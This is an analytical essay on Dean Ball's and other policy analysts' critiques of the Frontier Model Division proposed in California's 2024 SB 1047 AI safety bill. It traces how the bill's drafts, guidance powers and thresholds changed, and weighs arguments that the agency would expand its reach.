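# Dean Ball's and other policy analysts' critique of the frontier-model agency proposed in California's SB 1047

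## February to May 2024: the proposed agency and the first objections

Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) was a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks from the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. It would have required their developers to test them for dangerous abilities, write and follow a safety plan, and remain able to shut them down. Early drafts would also have created a regulator, the Frontier Model Division ("frontier models" are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time). The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. The final version no longer included the Division but would still have created a Board of Frontier Models.

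Much of the opposition concerned what the bill would cost developers, but some policy analysts, including Dean Ball, also worried about the agency. Ball was then at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, and later moved to the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. In February, he first objected to the agency's fees, its mix of roles and its discretion. How fair those objections were depends a good deal on which draft of the bill one reads. By the summer, he and others were arguing that a body like the Division would gain power through the advice it published and would come to regulate AI in general.

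### What the bill covered

Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored it, which in California means that these advocacy groups backed it from outside the legislature. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis for a 2 April hearing, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), lists them alongside the main opponents, the tech-industry group Chamber of Progress and a coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce.

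The duties fell on developers of "covered models". As introduced, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Wiener told the Judiciary Committee that the largest models to date had probably used about a tenth of that. A model trained with less also qualified if developers could expect it to match such a model on the usual performance benchmarks. So did one that fell short on a particular benchmark but was "of otherwise similar general capability", a phrase the bill left undefined. An amended version dated 8 April, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), no longer included that last test. On 5 June a further version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation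 for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), removed the benchmark test and required that the computing power also cost more than $100 million at market rates.

The harms in view were very large ones. A model had a "hazardous capability" if someone could use it to bring about any of the following, in a way that would be much harder without it:

- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack with mass casualties;
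- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- at least $500 million of damage from a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human;
- other threats of comparable severity.

Before training began, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. A developer that made this determination certified it to the Division under penalty of perjury and avoided most of the other duties. A developer that could not make it could still train the model, but had to meet nine requirements, including cybersecurity, a shutdown capability and a detailed safety protocol. It then had to test the finished model, certify its compliance every year until it could make the determination, and report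 any safety incident within 72 hours.

### The Division's powers and the Attorney General's

The February text placed the Division inside the state's Department of Technology, which is part of the Government Operations Agency, and gave it twelve duties. Several were clerical or advisory. The Division would review the annual certifications and publish summaries of them. It would publish incident reports with the names removed, host confidential meetings where developers could compare safety practices, and answer the legislature's questions about AI bills. It would also appoint a committee to advise the Governor on when AI might justify a state of emergency.

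The Division's other duties were more important. It was to issue guidance, standards and best practices sufficient to prevent unreasonable risks, including "more specific requirements" on the duties the bill imposed on developers. It would also accredit outside auditors to certify that developers met those standards, advise the Attorney General on possible violations, and charge developers fees to cover its costs. The clauses on developers gave it further powers. It could add criteria for the safety protocol, and any risk it had already identified would count as foreseeable in judging a developer's safety determination.

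Only the Attorney General could sue to enforce the law. The Division could not license a model, veto a training run, impose a fine or take anyone to court. The February wording left the Attorney General little choice, because it provided that the office "shall commence a civil action" if it had reasonable cause to believe that someone was violating the law. A court could then order a model shut down or deleted, and could impose a penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones.

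While the bill was still in the Senate, its supporters thought this left the Division too weak. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked for the bill either to let the Division audit developers or to require audits by independent firms. The California Senate Judiciary Committee likewise suggested that Wiener might strengthen the Division and the Attorney General.

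### Guidance that developers had to follow

The February text gave the Division's guidance more force than agency guidance normally has, through a defined term, "covered guidance". The term included guidance from the Division and from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body. It also included industry best practices, safety practices that experts in universities or nonprofits commonly recognised, and the applicable standards of standard-setting organisations. A developer had to "incorporate" all of this when judging whether its model was safe. If it could not make a safety determination, it had to "implement all covered guidance".

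The statute would have required developers to carry out the Division's guidance. A developer who ignored it would have been in violation, and the Attorney General could have sued. Developers could have avoided this requirement by certifying a model as safe before training it, but the California Senate Judiciary Committee thought most would probably be unable to do so. The guidance would therefore probably have been binding for most covered models.

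Wiener had left the definition open on purpose, arguing that the field was still changing and that nobody could yet specify all the right guidelines or name the bodies that would write them. The committee's staff acknowledged the difficulty but called the language "arguably overly vague". The industry coalition called it unworkable and wanted California to wait for the federal AI Safety Institute to finish its own standards.

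By 5 June the definition was narrower, covering only NIST's and the Division's guidance and industry practice, and only where these bore on the safety risks of models that might have hazardous capabilities. Developers still had to implement all of it. The amendments described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the analysis for a hearing on 18 June, replaced this duty with an instruction to "consider applicable guidance". Until mid-June, critics who said that the Division could make binding rules by issuing guidance were describing what the bill said. After that, they also had to argue that firms would feel compelled to follow guidance that the law only asked them to consider.

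### The February objections

Ball responded in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, the week the bill was introduced. *California's Effort to Strangle AI* deals mostly with the difficulty of certifying a model that does not yet exist and the effect on open-source developers, who release their models for anyone to download and modify, rather than with the proposed agency. Ball noted that he was not a lawyer and was not writing on behalf of Hoover or Stanford. He pointed out that a developer had to implement every source of covered guidance at once, and asked sarcastically whether the sources would never contradict one another.

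Ball devoted one paragraph to the agency itself. He observed that developers would fund it through fees, and that its work would go well beyond overseeing them to include writing standards and new regulations and advising the legislature. Because that kind of expertise is expensive, he expected the fees to be high, "perhaps even a kind of implicit tax on AI activity".

The bill's text supports part of this criticism. One office would have written the standards, reviewed developers' reports against them and advised the Attorney General on who had broken the law. Developers would have paid for all of it, including work that had little to do with overseeing them. But the bill capped the fees at the reasonable cost of running the office, and the Division could spend the money only after the legislature had appropriated it, so the fees would have been a poor way to raise revenue. The cap offered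 less protection against the office's costs rising over time, though Ball did not yet make that point. The February text also did not expressly give the Division power to make what Ball called "new regulations", but the difference may not have mattered much to developers, who had to implement all of its guidance.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, published *California's Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* on 20 February. Under the bill, developers would have to predict a model's abilities before training it or follow a nine-step regime that ITIF considered "entirely impractical". ITIF said that implementing all covered guidance would be "a tall order". It also warned that companies might leave the state, and that other states might copy the bill and fragment the national market. ITIF wanted national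 standards that would override state ones.

ITIF did not argue that the Division would expand, but it overstated the Division's initial powers, calling it an "enforcement authority" and suggesting that it could hold developers liable for a felony if others misused their models. The felony was perjury, which the Division had no role in prosecuting. Ball also warned that a developer who turned out to be wrong about safety would be guilty of perjury, but about a week later he conceded that the crime usually requires a knowing falsehood. The 8 April version of the bill protected developers who made an error in good faith if they reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until they complied with the other duties.

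That concession came in an exchange with Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter. Mowshowitz had accused Ball of reading the bill in the most extreme way possible. *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*, which Ball published in Hyperdimensional, quotes him at length. Mowshowitz wrote that critics of such rules tend to assume that "we enforce our laws as written, reliably and without discretion". He argued that nobody does this in practice, and that if every law were strictly enforced, "everyone would be in jail within the week".

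Ball had two answers. First, he saw no practicable way to analyse a bill except to assume that the state might enforce it more or less to the letter, particularly on a subject with so little case law. He granted that courts soften statutes, but they do so through litigation, which is slow and expensive and can bankrupt a young company. His second answer mattered more for what came later. If officials enforce laws selectively, he argued, "the issue quickly becomes whose discretion is decisive". He thought it would be the administrative state's, which political currents often move, whichever party is in office. He said executive agencies had spent two decades stretching existing law as far as it would go to exercise more power, and he saw no reason to expect anything different here.

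This is the first suggestion that the agency's formal powers might be a poor guide to its eventual ones. It was still only a presumption based on how American agencies behave, and it did not explain how this office's powers would change. Mowshowitz's general observation about lax enforcement also has a weakness, since it offers little reassurance when the bill required the Attorney General to sue. By 5 June the bill provided that the Attorney General "may" bring an action, which is closer to the enforcement he had described.

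In the same reply, Ball said he supported some AI regulation, including reporting requirements for frontier models and mandatory safety and reliability standards in particular industries.

### Juries and thresholds in May

The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May, according to Tech Policy Press. Ball then wrote about the bill again in *California Senate Passes SB 1047*, published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, and the agency was now much more central to his case. He guessed that it would start with dozens of staff and that filing a safety certification would cost a developer tens of thousands of dollars or more. He also wrote that fines would help pay for the agency, but the bill sent only fees to its fund.

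One of Ball's two new objections was that the Division could write the jury instructions for developers charged with perjury, and so would have wide scope to define the offence. This misdescribes the power, since neither the February wording of the provision nor its later amendment mentions perjury trials. In February the Division was to propose model instructions for lawsuits by people injured by a model's hazardous capability. An amendment made before 5 June changed this to lawsuits over violations of developers' duties, and left the Judicial Council, the policy-making body of California's courts, free to adopt or reject the proposals.

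A better objection still holds after this correction. The bill directed the Division to consider, among other factors, how rigorous and detailed a developer's safety protocol was and how it compared with those of similar companies. An office that had already told developers what a good protocol looked like would therefore also help guide jurors in judging whether one was inadequate. Ball worried that AI safety practice is a science still being worked out, that its leading practitioners disagree, and that outsiders do not even know what the top companies do.

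Ball's other objection was to the Division's role in deciding which models the law covered. The February bill had given it no such role, but by May the bill required the Division to issue guidance by 1 July 2026 on "technical thresholds and benchmarks" for deciding whether a model was a covered model. Ball interpreted this as a power to change the threshold, "conceivably widening its jurisdiction over time".

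Ball's claim went further than the bill's text. The bill itself set the threshold of 10^26 operations, and the Division's guidance could not change it. His summary also still listed the test of "similar general capability", which the Senate had dropped weeks before. But the benchmark test did leave room for discretion, because the bill did not name the benchmarks. The California Senate Judiciary Committee had asked in April who would determine them. The Division's guidance was the obvious place to do so, and this would have given the Division some influence over whether smaller models near the line were covered. The June amendments deleted the benchmark test and reduced the Division's task to issuing "information relevant to determining" coverage.

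Within two weeks the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had reversed direction. Its amendments gave the Division a power Ball had said it already had. From 2027, the Division could reset by regulation both the computing threshold and a separate threshold for fine-tuned models, which are existing models that someone has trained further. Only the legislature could change the $100 million floor for newly trained models. The committee acknowledged that the new power, together with the job of accrediting auditors, whose certificates would become compulsory in 2028, would let the Division decide whom the bill covered and "how strictly to enforce compliance".

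The committee's remedy was to have a new five-member Board of Frontier Models supervise the Division, which it moved from the Department of Technology directly into the Government Operations Agency. The Governor would appoint three members, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry and one from academia. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would each appoint one of the other two. The 3 July version of the California Legislature's *CA SB1047* kept both the Board and the Division.

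## June and July 2024: the argument that the agency would come to regulate AI in general

When the Assembly committee proposed letting the Division reset the computing thresholds, Ball had an actual power to cite. He discussed it in *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, which he published in Hyperdimensional in June, but he spent most of the essay on the incentives that employees of such an agency would have.

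Ball took SB 1047 as his template because he knew it well and because no other American bill of its kind was closer to becoming law. He meant the argument to cover any "model-based" regulator, one whose rules apply to an AI model and its developer, whatever people use the model for. (Use-based regulation, which most of the bill's critics preferred, applies to particular uses of AI and to those who deploy it.) He suspected that a model-based regulator "almost guarantees" that the state will end up blocking or hindering many beneficial uses of AI. The steps are roughly these:

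1. Over ten or twenty years, and perhaps sooner, AI will threaten the economic interests of organised groups with political influence, such as doctors, lawyers and teachers.
2. Regulators respond to pressure from such groups, and from politicians who are themselves under pressure from them.
3. The agency's staff will have little to do. If people start using AI for catastrophic attacks, the FBI and other agencies will step in. If they don't, the staff will be filing paperwork and waiting. Either way, a new agency wants to prove its worth.
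4. The largest general models will tend to outperform specialised ones, so the models that the agency oversees for catastrophic risk will also be the ones at work in schools and law firms.
5. When a powerful group objects to one of those uses, the agency can go back to the developer's safety paperwork and find fault with it. A stern letter, a subpoena or a lawsuit may follow.
6. Legislators who wanted something done reward the agency with more staff and more authority.

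Ball used schooling as an example. He imagined many parents teaching their children at home with AI, or moving them to private schools that use AI to cut costs, so that public schools lose pupils and then staff. Teachers' unions are among the most powerful political actors in California, and Ball expected many politicians to treat even the threat of these losses as an emergency. The unions and their allies would ask whether the models are biased, whether they follow the state curriculum, and what happens if a child asks one how to make a bomb.

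The Division would have no authority to investigate any of this ("at least not yet", Ball added). But it would be the agency that knew about frontier models, and its budget might be at risk. So its staff would re-examine the developer's safety certification and ask whether it gave the assurance the law required. Whatever the outcome of the resulting lawsuit, the legislators who had asked for help might widen the Division's powers the following year.

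This is a thought experiment, and Ball named no regulator that had gone through all six steps. Alan Rozenshtein, a University of Minnesota law professor who was writing with Ball at the time, called the argument a public choice critique, one that treats officials as having their own interests. He found it very interesting but had not decided whether he agreed.

### What the bill allowed without a new law

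Only the last step, granting more authority, requires new legislation. The others depend on politics, on how the technology develops, and on powers already in the bill, though these were weaker than in Ball's story.

In his argument about idle staff, Ball wrote that on paper their job was to receive documents and put them in a cabinet. The 3 July text from the California Legislature would also have required them to issue new threshold regulations every year, review their guidance every two years, draft model jury instructions and run two advisory committees. That makes boredom a less convincing motive. However, much of this work consisted of writing rules and advice, which gives lobbyists more to ask for than filing documents does.

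The lawsuit would also have been harder to bring than it sounds, because the July text gave the Division no subpoena power and still left lawsuits to the Attorney General. The maximum penalty for a first violation was about $10 million for a model that had only just passed the $100 million mark. A suit over paperwork alone could have led to such a penalty, but not to a court order to shut down or delete the model. A court could order that only if the model had caused injury, death, theft or harm to property, or posed an imminent risk to public safety.

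It would also have had to involve the right kind of danger, because the developer's duties concerned "critical harm", the July text's name for much the same disasters that the February bill had listed. A biased history lesson falls far short of that. Some of the wording that Ball's imaginary official studies, about a reasonable margin for safety, belonged to an exemption that the Assembly committee had just deleted. But the remaining standard was loose enough for his purpose. A developer's protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" against "unreasonable risk", and the bill's only explanation was that reasonable assurance did not mean certainty.

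People disagreed about how much protection the definition of critical harm would give. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* (August 2024) attributes the warning that regulators will look for things to regulate to both Ball and the economist Tyler Cowen. One reader of the guide imagined Governor Newsom seeing an offensive AI-generated image and telling the Attorney General to shut down the model behind it. In this scenario the Attorney General objects that the law covers only catastrophic harm, but the reader did not see what would stop the state from using the law for other purposes anyway. The definition ought to stop this in court, but a developer would have to pay for the litigation, and some would probably rather settle.

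### The threshold for fine-tuned models

Of the Division's legal powers, the one over fine-tuned models worried Ball most. The $100 million floor did not protect these models, because a model made by fine-tuning a covered model became covered itself once the fine-tuning took 3 × 10^25 operations, whatever it cost. The Division could change that threshold.

Ball wrote that the Division could change the threshold "at will". He saw "no reason why it could not" set different thresholds for different industries, or one low enough to cover virtually any model relevant to education or legal services.

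The bill put some limits on the Division's power to set new thresholds. Any new threshold had to reflect the scientific literature and widely accepted standards, and had to pick out the models that posed the greatest risk of critical harm. The Division also had to consider federal thresholds and take input from industry, academics and the open-source community. The Assembly's privacy committee, which wrote the provision granting this power, called the Division's discretion "considerably constrained". The bill also refers to a single fine-tuning threshold, so a special low threshold for schools would have been hard to defend in court.

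Even so, the committee's explanation suggests that the threshold might have fallen a long way without political pressure. Its staff doubted that 3 × 10^25 was the right number, because fine-tuning needs so little computation. They cited leaked figures, which they warned might be unreliable, indicating that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens (fragments of words). OpenAI's documentation suggested that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, some 65 million times fewer. If the Division had concluded that a small amount of fine-tuning could make a safe model dangerous, this evidence would have supported a much lower threshold.

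Crossing the threshold also moved responsibility for the model from the original developer to whoever had fine-tuned it. A company that adapted a frontier model for classrooms could have had to write a safety protocol, file an annual certification and, from 2028, hire an auditor. Ball was right that this could happen through regulation alone. But the new duties would still have concerned dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks. Lowering the threshold would have brought in more companies, but the Division would have needed a new law to judge how they taught history. In August the legislature removed most of this worry by adding a fixed floor of $10 million for fine-tuning, which the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) describes.

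The agency would come to regulate AI in general only if the legislature were willing to expand its authority. Legislators who want to regulate AI in schools can do so with or without a Frontier Model Division. Ball's argument therefore has to be that an existing agency makes this much easier, because it already has staff and files and wants to grow.

### Readers' objections

One reader of the Hyperdimensional essay shared Ball's concerns but drew the opposite conclusion. The reader expected a scandal involving AI sooner or later, and thought an agency like the Division would make small concessions in order to be seen to act. Without an agency, politicians would write a new law in the middle of a moral panic, and it would probably be broader and worse. Ball called this reasonable but said that industry and policy analysts should deal with such risks before they became scandals, and that there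 were "much lower cost ways" of doing so than creating a permanent agency. The reader agreed but was not hopeful, given the history of new media.

I think the reader has the stronger argument in this exchange, at least as far as it went. Ball's first two steps, about threatened interest groups and political pressure, apply to legislators at least as much as to regulators. If they are true, the pressure will exist whether or not the state creates an agency.

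Another reader argued that the agency could also drift toward leniency, since technology companies have lobbyists too and California would surely worry more about losing its AI industry than about losing pupils from its public schools. Ball replied that leaving the state would not help, since the bill applied to anyone who distributed a model there. A third reader noted that a company could still refuse to serve Californians. Ball accepted the rest of the argument. He called such leniency "textbook regulatory capture" and thought it quite likely, because the companies' fees would pay the Division's staff. He had left it out only because others had covered it well.

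That is a bigger concession than it looks, because an agency captured by AI companies would not act against AI tutors on behalf of the teachers' unions. It might act against the companies' smaller competitors, or do nothing at all. Ball can consistently say that the agency would be open to political influence from several directions and that this is bad, but it is harder to conclude from this that the agency would almost certainly block useful applications of AI.

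One reader who supported the bill accepted the argument. The reader already expected regulatory capture and agreed that the bill would do harm if catastrophic risks never materialised, but thought that harm was acceptable in exchange for protection in case they did. Ball said he probably could not do much to convince such a person. He was writing for people who thought the bill would have few or no downsides, and he believed Senator Wiener was one of them.

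Someone else compared the agency to an army, which nobody disbands just because no invasion has come. Ball answered that the national security services and law enforcement would do much to prevent AI catastrophes, as they do with other technologies. If the dangers became visible, he said, the politics would change and some federal agency would get new powers. Meanwhile, models kept improving and the predicted harms had not arrived. If they never did, he argued, California would have "two dozen government-employed 'LLM police'" and would at the very least be wasting money.

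The disagreement is about risk. Ball's answer works if there is some warning before serious damage occurs and Congress then moves fairly quickly. Someone who expects the first clear evidence to be a catastrophe has no reason to accept that answer. The agency could be worth having even if it drifted in the way Ball describes.

### Ball's alternatives

Asked whether a very detailed statute would avoid the problem, Ball said that narrow interventions were best left to the Attorney General or other law enforcement bodies. He objected to creating "people who do nothing but work on regulating advanced AI models all day". This follows from his third step, since an Attorney General's office has plenty of other work and does not need AI cases to justify its existence. But the office is still subject to politics, because California elects its Attorney General and the teachers' unions can campaign in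 that election too.

Ball also preferred laws about conduct to laws about models. He argued for this on *David Rubenstein, Dean Ball, and Alan Rozenshtein on AI Federalism* (2024), a podcast that the legal publication Lawfare released on 5 July. He said that the United States has no comprehensive computer law or electricity law, and that it regulates such technologies in a thousand different ways, wherever people's personal and commercial conduct raises questions of public policy. He expected AI policy to consist mostly of small improvements to existing law. He noted that Apple does not submit its operating systems to the government for approval. SB 1047 would not have required AI developers to get approval either, as his June essay acknowledged.

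His third proposal, made with Rozenshtein, was for Congress to pre-empt the states by reserving the regulation of AI models for the federal government. States could still regulate uses such as deepfakes. Rozenshtein argued on the podcast that the federal government was more likely to have the necessary expertise, and that how much risk to accept in return for AI's benefits is a question of values for the whole country to decide. He would accept it if Congress then took its time or passed nothing.

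David Rubenstein, a constitutional scholar at Washburn University, did not think Congress would ever forbid state rules on AI safety without replacing them. He also thought the line between regulating models and regulating uses was very fuzzy. The Institute for Law & AI (2025) later granted that a preference for uniform federal law probably improves legislation on average, but considered it a mistake for AI safety as things stood in June 2025.

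Federal pre-emption would do little to keep a model regulator from expanding into AI in general. A federal regulator would have the same idle staff and face the same lobbyists, and Ball had said that his argument covered model-based regulators generally. Pre-emption addresses a different complaint, that one state should not decide for the other forty-nine.

### Other critics of the Division

Most policy analysts who opposed the bill objected to what the Division would cost companies from the start. Ball was unusual in arguing that the agency would grow.

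In June, staff of the Abundance Institute, the International Center for Law & Economics, the R Street Institute and several other policy groups signed a joint letter to Wiener and the legislature. They objected to the Division's fees and to the expense of following guidance from several sources. They also predicted "an adversarial relationship" between the Division and developers, because the Division would have an incentive to go through companies' finances to check that none was secretly training a covered model. This prediction comes closest to Ball's point, since the Division would have a reason to look into companies outside its remit. But the signatories presented it as one more burden and did not suggest in the letter that the Division would begin to regulate what people did with AI.

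One of their complaints even weakens the argument that the agency would grow. They wrote that computing gets cheaper quickly, so a company might train a model covered by the law, and a competitor might train a similar one six months later for less than $100 million and escape it. If so, falling prices would steadily remove models of any given size from the Division's authority, and only the legislature could lower the $100 million threshold to bring them back.

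The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, used stronger language. In *California's Gift to Big Tech* (2024), published on 12 June, it called the Division a "bureaucratic Leviathan" with sweeping authority over companies "regardless of their size or resources", but it did not predict that this authority would grow. Heritage argued that compliance costs would crush small firms and entrench large ones, and it wanted rules about how people use AI instead. It thought the new $100 million floor was insufficient, but did not explain how a company with meager resources would spend that much on training one model.

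*California Rejects AI Regulatory Extremism*, which R Street published the day after the veto, described the bill as proposing a "general-purpose regulatory bureaucracy". Ball feared the Division would become one, but the bill did not set one up. More usefully, R Street pointed out that agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Aviation Administration already regulate AI within their own fields. It conceded that some of them may do so too aggressively, but their authority is confined to particular issues, so an aviation regulator that oversteps is still regulating aviation. A regulator of general-purpose models has no such natural boundary.

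### Nuclear plants, noise and steamboats

Ball and his readers drew on several precedents between February and August, but only two concern an agency or a law outgrowing its purpose. One is Ball's February claim in Hyperdimensional that executive agencies stretch existing law. This is the right kind of precedent, but he gave no examples, so it is hard to judge how closely any of them would resemble the Division.

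The other came from a reader of the June essay, who was reminded of the California Environmental Quality Act. The reader said people use that law to sue over all sorts of things, including noise from college students as a form of pollution. Ball agreed, and added that these problems can get worse "the more general purpose and ambient something is". The act is a good example of a law spreading well beyond what most people would call its subject, but it spread through lawsuits, which residents and campaign groups can bring themselves. Under the July text of SB 1047, only the Attorney General could sue over the safety rules, though the Labor Commissioner could enforce some protections for whistleblowers.

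The example of nuclear power is about delay. Ball used it in February to show that officials do sometimes enforce rules to the letter, and it came up again under the June essay as a technology that gave the world weapons but not enough clean energy. The regulators in that example were strict within their own field and did not expand into others. His comparison with personal computers, in *SB 1047 is Amended*, published in August, is about liability. He asked readers to imagine a law in 1984, the year of the first Macintosh, that made manufacturers legally responsible for any major harm people did with a computer. The industry would probably have been worse for it, but the example does not involve an agency.

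On the Lawfare podcast Ball also mentioned steam engines, which were in wide use before anyone understood thermodynamics, to show that uncertainty about how a new technology works is normal. That uncertainty was also dangerous. Boiler explosions killed so many passengers on American rivers that Congress passed a safety law in 1838, but it left local judges to appoint inspectors and did not define what counted as safe. A stricter law in 1852 was still enforced locally. In 1865 the Sultana, overloaded and with a badly repaired boiler, exploded near Memphis and probably killed more than 1,700 people. In 1871 Congress created a central Steamboat Inspection Service with qualified inspectors and the power to write rules.

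This is a decent argument for expert, centralised oversight, and for having it before the worst accident. The Service also had a wider remit than the earlier inspectors, since it licensed captains and mates and could limit passenger numbers. But Congress added those powers openly, and they dealt with the same danger. The Service regulated steam on ships, not steam engines in general, which makes it more like the sector regulators that R Street favours than like the Division.

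Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 is closer to Ball's fear about threatened industries. It limited self-propelled vehicles to four miles an hour on open roads and two in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Railway and horse-carriage interests had lobbied for strict limits, though they went directly to Parliament rather than through an agency. The flag and the low speed limits survived in some form until 1896.

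## August 2024: the amended bill and the dispute over whether the agency was gone

On 15 August 2024, SB 1047 came out of the Assembly Appropriations Committee without the Frontier Model Division. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* notes that the AI company Anthropic had asked for its removal, among other changes. Ball concluded that the Division had survived under another name, while the bill's sponsors said it was gone. According to Tech Policy Press, the Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate passed it a day later.

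Two other August changes affect the argument about the agency. Developers now had to take "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law, to prevent unreasonable risk, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" against it. The Attorney General could now seek a fine from a developer for violating its safety duties only if the violation caused injury, death, theft or harm to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

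### Where the Division's duties went

Nathan Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. In the Fund's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, he wrote that Wiener had moved the Division's three most important responsibilities to the existing Government Operations Agency because stakeholders worried about "excessive institutional overhead". That answers a complaint about overhead, but Ball had objected in June to what the Division would become.

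The table compares the Division's functions in the California Legislature's 3 July text with those in its enrolled bill, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the version that went to the Governor.

| The Division's function in July | Who had it in the final bill | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Update the computing thresholds every year | Government Operations Agency, with the Board's approval | New $10 million floor for fine-tuned models |
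| Issue guidance on preventing critical harm | Government Operations Agency, with the Board's approval | New guidance every year, consistent with federal guidance |
| Issue guidance on audits | Government Operations Agency, with the Board's approval | Became binding regulations |
| Receive safety protocols, compliance filings and incident reports | Attorney General | Developers also had to publish redacted protocols and audit reports |
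| Publish summaries of the filings and anonymised incident reports | Nobody | |
| Advise the Attorney General on possible violations | Nobody | |
| Propose model jury instructions | Nobody | The bill itself listed four factors for judging reasonable care |
| Charge developers fees | Nobody | The Division's fund disappeared too |
| Advise on AI emergencies, with a committee | Nobody | |
| Run an open-source advisory committee | Nobody | The open-source community kept its seat on the Board |
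| Publish inflation-adjusted dollar amounts | Nobody | The yearly adjustment remained |

The Board of Frontier Models, which had supervised the Division, took over none of these functions outright, but it now had to approve the Agency's regulations and guidance before they took effect. It also grew from five members to nine. The Governor would appoint five, including new experts in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The Speaker of the Assembly would appoint two academics who knew about AI, and the Senate Rules Committee would appoint two members with no required field of expertise.

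### "In all but name"

In *SB 1047 is Amended*, published in Hyperdimensional, Ball wrote that the Division "still exists in all but name" because the Board now had most of its important functions, including the power to issue guidelines on model safety. He still listed the Division among his three main criticisms of the bill, calling it a "political economy nightmare" that would hire people without the right expertise and bend to political pressure.

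Brian Chau, another opponent, went further in From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, accusing Wiener of renaming the Division as the Board and the Center for AI Safety of misleading people by advertising the Division's "elimination". The renaming claim is wrong, because the California Assembly's privacy committee had proposed in June to put the Division under the Board, and the July text contained both. The sponsors were also open about what was left. Directly under the heading that Chau objected to, Calvin listed the three powers that had moved to the Agency and said the Board would oversee them.

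Ball and Calvin disagreed about which body would write the guidance, and Calvin was right. Under the enrolled text, the Agency issues the guidance and regulations, and the Board can only approve or reject them. The *Guide to SB 1047* makes the same mistake as Ball, describing the Board as issuing guidance. So does Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), which defends the bill against its critics and describes a "streamlined" Board in place of a broader Division.

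The division of labour between the Board and the Agency matters a little for Ball's argument. Only the Agency could start a new initiative, but it needed the Board to finish one. This was a weak check on a Governor who wanted more regulation, because the Agency is part of the Governor's administration and the Governor would appoint most of the Board.

Scott Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thought the bill now centralised oversight and enforcement in the Attorney General. He described the Board and the Agency's new duties as an alternative to "a new sub-agency". This is fair as to the filings and lawsuits, but he gave less weight to the power to write rules and guidance, which was the part that worried Ball and which the August amendments left almost intact.

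The phrase "in all but name" therefore fits the Division's rule-writing but not the Division as an office, since its fees, its fund and its routine review of individual developers were all gone. In late August, Ball himself put it differently on The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*, recorded with Calvin and the software entrepreneur Steve Newman. He said that the Division "itself is gone", with some of its powers cut back and others moved into the Agency.

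### How guidance could become a rule

The February version of the bill required many developers to implement the Division's guidance. From June, the bill required them only to consider it, and the final text kept that wording. It said a developer "shall consider" industry best practices and applicable guidance from the Agency, two federal bodies and other reputable standard-setters. A company that considered the Agency's guidance but decided to do something else would have complied with that clause.

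Ball predicted that the guidelines would become "de facto rules" whatever their legal force. He did not explain how in the essay, but the bill suggests a mechanism. Developers had to take reasonable care, and nobody could say in advance exactly what that meant for a frontier model. If something went wrong, a court would decide. Official guidance would be obvious evidence in court, so a cautious developer would follow it to avoid having to explain why it hadn't.

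Suppose the Agency recommended a particular test of whether outsiders could strip a model of its safeguards. A developer could legally use a different test. But if someone then used the model in a catastrophic attack, the Attorney General could ask why the company had skipped the state's recommended test. Most corporate lawyers would rather run the recommended one. Once the leading companies were all running it, the others would face more pressure to do the same, because one of the bill's four factors was whether a developer's protocol was inferior to those of companies with comparably powerful models.

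The bill's supporters accepted much of this. Calvin said on the podcast that the Agency's guidelines would partly inform what reasonable care meant, though developers would not have to follow them. Mowshowitz called "shall consider" a weak standard and read the clause as clarifying that guidance would count towards what is reasonable. So both sides expected the guidance to have some weight in court but disagreed about how much.

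The enrolled text suggests that guidance would have mattered a moderate amount. None of the four factors mentions it. They cover the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compares with other companies' protocols, and how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risks. But all four are "relevant but not conclusive", which leaves room for other evidence. The August amendments removed a more direct way for the regulator to influence juries. Under the July text, the Division was to propose model jury instructions that covered how to take its own regulations into account.

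But the Agency's guidance could still include "more specific components of, or requirements under" the developer's duties. That is strange wording for advice that developers were free to reject, and a company's lawyers would notice it. The bill also contained no safe harbour, so following the guidance would not have guaranteed protection.

Ball feared that the result would in essence be strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault. This does not fit well with his prediction about guidelines. If courts treated the guidelines as the rules, a developer that had followed them would have a good defence, but under strict liability, following them would not protect it. He had preferred Anthropic's proposal as he understood it (he noted that some people read it differently), under which a company's liability would have depended largely on the quality of its safety plan. The final bill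 made the plan one of several considerations, which is less predictable for developers, but the Attorney General would still have had to show a lack of reasonable care.

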